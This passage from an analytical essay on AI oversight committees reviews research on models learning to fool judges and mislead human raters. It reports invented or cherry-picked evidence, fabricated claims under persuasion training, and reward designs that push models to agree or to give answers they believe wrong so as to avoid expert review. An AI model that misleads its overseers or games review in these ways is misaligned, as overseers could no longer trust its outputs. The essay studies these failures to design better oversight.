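| Share of initially detectable errors that later fooled the judge | 82% | 41% |

The 3B judge had the larger lead, so under the gap explanation it should have taken at least as long to fool. But the model trained on its verdicts fooled it about 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison gave a similar result. Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUROC were also less deeply fooled by the end (rank correlation −0.69).

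This is encouraging but weak evidence. Wang could not statistically separate the two explanations with only 12 combinations, and in all but one of them the judge was at least as large as the model it judged. The exception was a 0.6B judge that solved the problems about as well as its 1.5B model, so the experiment included no case resembling an expert far behind the models. The judges also answered yes or no without reasoning first. Size did not reliably predict how often a judge was fooled, since judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended up fooled to very different degrees (37%, 67% and 85%).

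The two explanations are also hard to separate because a judge's ability depends on which model's answers it is judging. All four judges that Wang paired with both models had a lower AUROC on the larger model's answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger. An expert could therefore become a worse judge as the models improve, even if the expert's knowledge stays the same. The useful measurement is how well the expert distinguishes the current models' right answers from their wrong ones on the current questions.

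### From model judges to human ones

The closest evidence about people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a model that predicts human ratings. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to check output from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

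Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. With the reward designed for the reading task, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The reading model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the passage. The programming model wrote less readable code that still passed the simple tests people tend to try.

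These models had no critic, so the experiment shows what happens to human judges in a setup similar to Kenton's baseline. The models were small and from 2023, and the judges had limited time. But the judges could read the passages and run the programs themselves, and training the models against an imitation of human judgement was still enough to mislead them.

Nobody seems to have run the matching experiment with human judges and a trained critic. Debate helped human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues, but the models that wrote the arguments had not been trained on any verdicts. Training could make those arguments much less honest. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that when researchers rewarded models for changing the beliefs of a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100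 training steps. That listener was another model, but people have also proved poor at noticing false claims. A critic could expose some fabrications, though Kenton's critic fabricated claims itself when its judge was weak.

Experts are unlikely to supply such rewards directly because it would take too much of their time. Wells and colleagues used 512 debates per training step, so 100 steps would require 51,200 verdicts. At five minutes each, that is more than two years of full-time work for one person. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect models to do the judging, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. Developers might then use the expert's verdicts to train or test the judge model, which could inherit the expert's mistakes and add its own.

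A project could instead use the expert's verdicts only as labels for the disputed questions. This should put much less pressure on the expert, because the models would not get thousands of attempts to find out what wins approval. They would still learn the expert's misconceptions, and if the project repeated this with each new generation of models, arguments that had persuaded the expert would gradually become more common.

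In either case, the developer can mix in equally hard questions with known answers, measure J throughout training, and stop when it falls. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller models and checking the results with a more powerful one. That works for research on debate, but a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use.

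## How training can push models to agree

Judge hacking corrupts the verdicts on disputes, but training can also stop disputes from arising, because it can make committee members give the same answer more often. This is good if they agree because they have learned the truth, but dangerous if they agree because of consensus pressure, which is any feature of training that makes models agree whether or not they are right.

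### Telling the two apart

The dispute rate can fall whether training makes models more accurate or less accurate. Suppose two copies of a model answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is correct 60% of the time. They disagree on 48% of the questions. Two copies that are each correct 40% of the time also disagree on 48%. The disagreement disappears if training makes the first pair always right or the second pair always wrong.

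The error rate separates the two cases. For a committee of two models that each err at rate e, the earlier formulas give

d / e = 2 − (1 + m) · b/e

where d is the dispute rate, b is the share of questions both get wrong, and m is how often their wrong answers then match. If the models improve without their mistakes becoming more alike, b/e and m stay the same, and disputes fall in proportion to errors. If disputes fall faster than errors, the remaining errors overlap more. On yes-or-no questions the flagged share is exactly half of d/e.

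Committee B's models err on 10% of questions and disagree on 10.4%. Suppose one training run halves both figures and leaves the overlap unchanged, so that shared errors fall from 3.6% of questions to 1.8%. Suppose another run reduces errors only to 9% but cuts disagreements to 3%. Disagreements can then cover at most three of the nine percentage points of error, so the models share errors on at least 6% of questions. Shared errors, which disagreement does not reveal, have therefore grown by at least two-thirds from the original 3.6%, even though each model is slightly more accurate.

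Disputes can fall quickly for reasons other than the training method. The questions that remain difficult may mislead any model, and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. A fairer test would also train copies of the same models on true answers to the same accuracy. If this second pair disagrees more often, the difference comes from the training signal. Both versions of the test need questions with known answers.

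### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority-vote reward is the plainest case of consensus pressure, because it pays a model for agreeing with itself. Developers like it because it needs no answer key, which also makes it tempting for questions that experts cannot mark. The best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), works like this:

1. The model answers a question K times.
2. A program finds the most common answer.
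3. Each attempt that gave this answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With K = 3, the majority is right with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If a model is right 40% of the time, its majority answer is correct only 35.2% of the time, so training moves the model further from the truth. Training moves the model towards the truth if it is right 60% of the time, because the majority answer is then correct 64.8% of the time.

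Most versions compare each attempt with its group's average, so unanimous groups have no effect and the model learns only from groups that split two to one. For the model at 40%, 28.8% of groups split in favor of the right answer and 43.2% in favor of the wrong one.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, and Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, both derive the average effect. For K = 3 it comes to

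dp/dt = c · p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1)

where t is training time and c is a positive constant that depends mainly on the learning rate. The last factor sets the direction. Below one half it is negative and p falls towards 0, and above one half it is positive and p rises towards 1. At exactly one half the average push is zero, but this point is unstable, because any small departure grows.

Taking more samples makes this worse for a model that starts out correct less than half the time. With 63 samples instead of three, the model at 40% produces a correct majority only about 5% of the time, because a larger vote more reliably picks the answer the model already prefers.

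Real questions usually have several possible wrong answers, so the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. A model that is right 40% of the time can therefore still improve if its wrong answers are spread among many alternatives. The danger is greatest when one wrong answer is especially likely, as with a popular misconception.

When two answers start with similar probabilities, chance can decide which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, simulated a question with ten options and two close leaders, and the runner-up won in 30% of the runs. They also trained three small language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they continued training on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its winner. These answers were single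 letters, so the result may not hold for long written answers.

This randomness has some value for a committee, because two separately trained copies of the simulated model would settle on different answers in about 42% of cases, and the expert would then see the question. But if both copies start with a strong preference for the same wrong answer, they would almost always both give that answer after separate training.

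### When training collapses

Training a model on its own votes often improves it at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues found that with longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In extreme cases, the model gave the same answer to every problem. Bingxiang He and colleagues (2026), whose results Ding summarises, found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, but training on 512 or more consistently ended with the model earning rewards for wrong answers.

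A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual mathematics problems while three models trained on answers chosen by their own votes. Over two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems were solvable at first but solved less often after training, and 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because it leaves out improvement on problems the models could already solve some of the time. The results also varied widely by model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of the problems, Qwen2.5-7B at 13.8%, and Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them, at 0.8%. Llama's overall score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

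Among the problems that Llama eventually got wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the last third. An overseer comparing the model's samples early on could have noticed that they disagreed and sent those problems to an expert, but later there was no disagreement to notice.

Ding's explanation for the effect of the number of problems is that a model uses the same parameters for all of them. In his simplified model, the preference z_i on problem i changes at the rate

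dz_i/dt = (η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · average of F

where η is the learning rate, N is the number of problems, and F is the push that a problem's own votes produce. The first term makes the model more certain of its current answer to that problem, and it shrinks as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term comes from parameters that move every answer in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number, and λ measures their strength. It does not shrink with N, because all the problems contribute to it.

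If equal numbers of problems favour each answer, their effects on the shared parameters cancel. Random sampling soon upsets this balance, and the imbalance grows while the model is still undecided, which for K = 3 means its probability of giving an answer is between about 21% and 79%. With more problems, the model stays undecided on each one for longer, so the shared bias towards one answer has more time to become dominant.

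In Ding's simulation, the model started each problem with a 62% preference for one answer, and that answer was right on 80% of the problems. With fewer than about 536 problems, accuracy stayed near its starting level. With more, the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem, and accuracy fell to chance. This threshold is close to the range that He and colleagues found, but it doesn't confirm their result, because Ding chose the value of λ.

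He then trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. A version whose design cancelled the shared tilt never collapsed, and adding the tilt back restored the collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a language model. Even for the small network, predictions made before training about whether it would collapse were right in 71% of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

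Collapse would be harder to notice if committee members drifted towards the same answer, because the committee would appear to be getting better. Two members that collapsed to different answers would disagree constantly, and the overseer would soon notice.

### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows that a wrong majority does not always do harm, even though the equation for a single question suggests it does. A training step combines many questions, and a question's own votes account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The other questions account for the rest, so if most of them reward sound reasoning, the model may improve even on a question where the vote was wrong.

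Wilson and colleagues tested this by calculating the updates that a training step would make with majority votes and with true answers, using the same responses. They compared the two updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still favoured the right answer on 82% of them.

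They also made some of the true labels wrong on purpose. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

| Source of the reward | Responses marked wrongly | Cosine with training on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
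| True answers, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Labeling mistakes that follow a common rule, here a preference for certain lengths, add up and can reverse the direction of training. Random mistakes largely cancel out because they push training in different directions. Whether the mistakes share a cause therefore matters much more than how many there are.

Training on true answers still gave better final results than training on majority votes. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 84.5% when the model trained on true answers and 77.2% when it trained on majority votes. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than random errors would. They trained only one model and stopped soon after its answers began to grow more erratic, so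 their results do not contradict the collapses others saw in longer runs.

Ding and Wilson describe the same process with different outcomes. What many questions have in common affects the shared parameters most. Wrong votes do little harm when the common element is a sound method of solving problems, but if it is a bias, the bias spreads. A field-wide misconception would produce wrong votes on many related questions, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote reward to fail in such cases.

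### Models that reward each other

A model that votes on its own answers may come to agree with its committee only by accident. *Co-RL* rewards agreement directly. Two models with separate parameters each answer the same question K times, and each earns a reward for matching the other's majority answer. Yang and colleagues designed this to prevent a model from confirming its own mistakes.

Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that models A and B answer correctly, and let V(p) be the probability that a majority of K samples is right. Then

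dp_A/dt = q(p_A) · (2V(p_B) − 1)

dp_B/dt = q(p_B) · (2V(p_A) − 1)

where q is always positive and affects only the speed. Each model's direction depends entirely on the other. If B's majority is usually right, A improves, and if it is usually wrong, A gets worse.

When one of p_A and p_B starts above one half and the other below it, the two models move towards each other. Yang and colleagues prove that both end up right if p_A + p_B is greater than 1 and both end up wrong if it is less than 1. The proof assumes that there is only one wrong answer and that both models learn at the same rate.

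| A right at the start | B right at the start | They disagree at the start | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 74% of the time | Both right |
| 70% | 20% | 62% of the time | Both wrong |
| 60% | 60% | 48% of the time | Both right |
| 40% | 40% | 48% of the time | Both wrong |

In the second row, B's majority of three is right only 10.4% of the time, so A trains on mostly wrong labels and its accuracy falls quickly. A's majority is right 78.4% of the time, which raises B's accuracy, but A's falls below one half before B's can rise above it. After that, each model trains the other toward the wrong answer.

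The condition p_A + p_B > 1 means that the model favouring the right answer must be surer of it than the other model is of the wrong one. This kind of training therefore settles disputes in favour of the more confident model, without anyone seeing them. It resembles the agreement trap, in which two models persuade each other of a wrong answer, except that here training builds the error into the models.

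Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two models, A and B, that have opposite strengths. On half the questions, A is right 90% of the time and B 20%, and on the other half the figures are reversed. Each model would end up right on half the questions if it trained on its own votes, and on all of them if it trained on the other's.

If the models are slightly weaker, with figures of 80% and 10% instead, training on each other's votes makes both wrong on every question. Training on their own votes would again leave each model right on half the questions, but never the same half, so they would disagree on every question. An expert would have many disputes to settle, but each would include the right answer.

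Yang and colleagues tested the method by training pairs of small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and evaluating them on seven benchmarks. The best version raised average scores by 3.0 to 7.9 points. All four models scored 0.4 to 1.9 points higher than the same models trained on true answers. Rewards from a peer also prevented the late collapse seen when the 7B and 8B models learned from their own votes.

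Pairs made of two copies of the same model soon reached high agreement. Mixed pairs kept disagreeing on more problems and were more accurate for most of the training. The best version paired models from different families and gave one of them reworded questions.

| How the pair was made | Average agreement at the end |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the same model | 79.8% |
| Two model families | 68.4% |
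| Two families, one with reworded questions | 60.4% |

Across 12 runs, lower agreement correlated with a larger improvement over training on a model's own votes (correlation 0.88). This fits the theory, because a peer can correct a model only where their errors differ. It also suggests that what helps training partly overlaps with what helps oversight, since the differences that make a peer useful also produce disputes.

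An agreement rate cannot show which disagreements went away, though. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer to 1.8% of 500 mathematics problems, while two samples from Qwen2.5-7B did so on 5.2%. Repeating that count on new problems after training, along with measuring the error rate, would show whether the two models had learned correct answers or only each other's mistakes.

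### Indirect pressure to agree

Few developers would deliberately reward a committee for unanimity, but ordinary training decisions can have a similar effect.

Shared training data is the most familiar way training can push models to agree. *Co-RL* reports how often exactly one of two answers to the same problem was right, before any reinforcement learning. This happened 29.4% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 24.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and a smaller model from the same family, and 19.0% for two samples from Qwen2.5-7B. Models from the same family make more similar mistakes, but they share an architecture and training methods as well as data, so these figures do not show how much the data alone contributes.

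Distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce a stronger model's answers, could give the same errors to models that otherwise have little in common. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 6% of questions, and two students each independently pick up 90% of its errors. Both students will then give the same wrong answer on about 4.9% of questions, before counting any mistakes of their own. Models from two companies that distil from the same teacher would therefore be less independent than they appear. This argument is based on how distillation works, and the 90% is only illustrative.

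A shared reward judge could also push models to agree. If the judge favours answers that repeat a popular misconception, training on its verdicts pushes every model towards that misconception. Wilson and colleagues measured part of this process and found that an off-the-shelf reward model's errors were much more similar across questions than the errors of majority votes. The effect on the direction of training was small but measurable, with a cosine of 0.982. They tested one model at a time, so the claim that two different models would drift towards the same wrong answers is still an inference.

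Training every member on the same expert verdicts is a more serious problem for disagreement routing, because it is the obvious way to use them. In Committee B, if the expert is right in 70% of the disputes where one model has the right answer, 840 wrong answers remain in every 10,000 questions, and 360 of them are shared errors.

If both models then learned every label perfectly, they would both give those 840 wrong answers and no longer disagree on any of the questions. There would be no more wrong answers than after the expert's review, but both models would now share all of them. Their error rate would have fallen from 10% to 8.4%, and their dispute rate from 10.4% to zero. Real models do not learn their labels perfectly and would still disagree on new questions, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect but exaggerates its size.

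The last kind of pressure comes from the cost of review. Expert time is expensive, so a project might subtract something from a model's reward whenever its answer starts a dispute. Suppose a model thinks answer X has a 60% chance of being right and Y has 40%, and it expects the other member to answer Y nine times out of ten. It earns 1 for a right answer and loses c if the question goes to review. Its expected rewards are

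answer X: 0.6 − 0.9c

answer Y: 0.4 − 0.1c

Once c exceeds 0.25, the model does better by giving the answer it believes is probably wrong. It would need to predict the other member's answers, but models that train together on many similar questions could learn to do that. A model might also learn to give vague answers that the comparison program counts as a match.

The project may create this incentive without any explicit penalty. Suppose it treats matching answers as correct and rewards both models for them, but rewards only the winner of each dispute. If the expert would side with X 60% of the time, the same model earns a reward 64% of the time by answering X and 94% of the time by answering Y, mainly because nobody checks matching answers. Reinforcement learning on the project's own labels would therefore teach models to avoid the expert's review, even if the expert's judgement is good.

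People can apply the same pressure when they choose between models. A manager who looks only at expert hours will prefer Committee B to Committee A, even though B has many more shared errors. To avoid this, a project should pay for review from a fixed budget and keep the number of disputes out of both the models' rewards and the criteria for choosing models. These arguments about incentives follow from simple arithmetic, but experiments are needed to show how strongly real models would respond.

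### Ways to preserve disagreement

Developing the models separately removes the most causes of agreement at once. Each model would need its own training data, teachers and reward judge. Buying models from different companies does not guarantee any of these and, among frontier models, adds little independence. The main drawback is the need for a second development programme. *Co-RL* needs twice the parameters and training compute of a single model, although Yang and colleagues found that it still outperformed the comparison method when both had the same budget.

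Rewording the questions for one member takes far fewer resources, and in *Co-RL* it came with lower agreement and better scores. It can help when the wording of a question misleads models, but it is unlikely to help when a model has learned something false and would give the same wrong answer however the question was phrased. Some of the added disputes may also come from confusion about the new wording, which would waste the expert's time.

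A project can also keep one member that never trains on the committee's verdicts. This member cannot learn the expert's mistakes from the verdicts, so it may still disagree after the other members have learned those mistakes. Comparing it with the trained members also provides a direct check on training. If the trained members used to disagree on a question and now agree with each other but not with this member, someone should look at that question again.

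The drawback is that the untouched member becomes less accurate than the trained ones. Suppose the trained members now share wrong answers on 3% of questions and are right on the rest, while the untouched member is wrong on 12%. Suppose also that it gives the same wrong answer on half of the questions the trained members get wrong, and the right answer on the other half. It will then disagree with them on 12% of questions, but they will be wrong in only one in eight of those disagreements. An expert could review a random sample of the disagreements to look for patterns, but reviewing all of them might cost more than the project was meant to save.

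The untouched member should be used to check the others, not to train them. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen copy of a model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current version but much less useful for training. When Yang and colleagues used a fixed 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to supply the rewards for a 7-billion-parameter one, the larger model averaged 55.8%, compared with 57.4% when the two learned together. If a project has enough questions whose answers come from formal proofs or later events, it could instead use those to keep the separate member up to date.

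Rewarding dissent would directly change the incentive to agree, but rewarding disagreement regardless of whether it is correct is a mistake. The critics that were rewarded for rejections learned to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Varied answers can also be uninformative. When Ding's small Transformer was trained with a bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers balanced, it stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed a different pattern unrelated to the task.

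Lin and colleagues tried a gentler method that needs no answer key. They measured the flip rate, which is how often a problem's majority answer changes from one training step to the next. While the flip rate was high, they gave a small reward to any minority answer that at least a quarter of the samples supported. With this reward, average scores rose from 24.1% to 27.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.5% for Qwen3-4B. The method preserves alternative answers while the majority is still changing, but it rewards wrong minority answers as well as correct ones, and it doesn't help on questions where the model is confidently wrong from the start.

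For a committee, the reward could depend on whether the dissenter turns out to be right. If a correct dissent earns R and a mistaken one costs L, a model gains from dissenting when its chance of being right exceeds

L / (R + L)

With R at 3 and L at 1, the threshold is 25%. The project can raise or lower it depending on how many false alarms the expert has time to review. A low threshold makes sense when shared errors would be serious.

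Rewarding models for correct dissent works only if something reliable decides who was right. If the expert decides, a model that correctly rejects the expert's misconception will lose reward each time it disagrees, and it will learn not to. Rewards should therefore be based only on planted questions, formal proofs and later outcomes. The models must also be unable to tell which questions are rewarded this way, or they may learn to dissent on those and agree on all the others.
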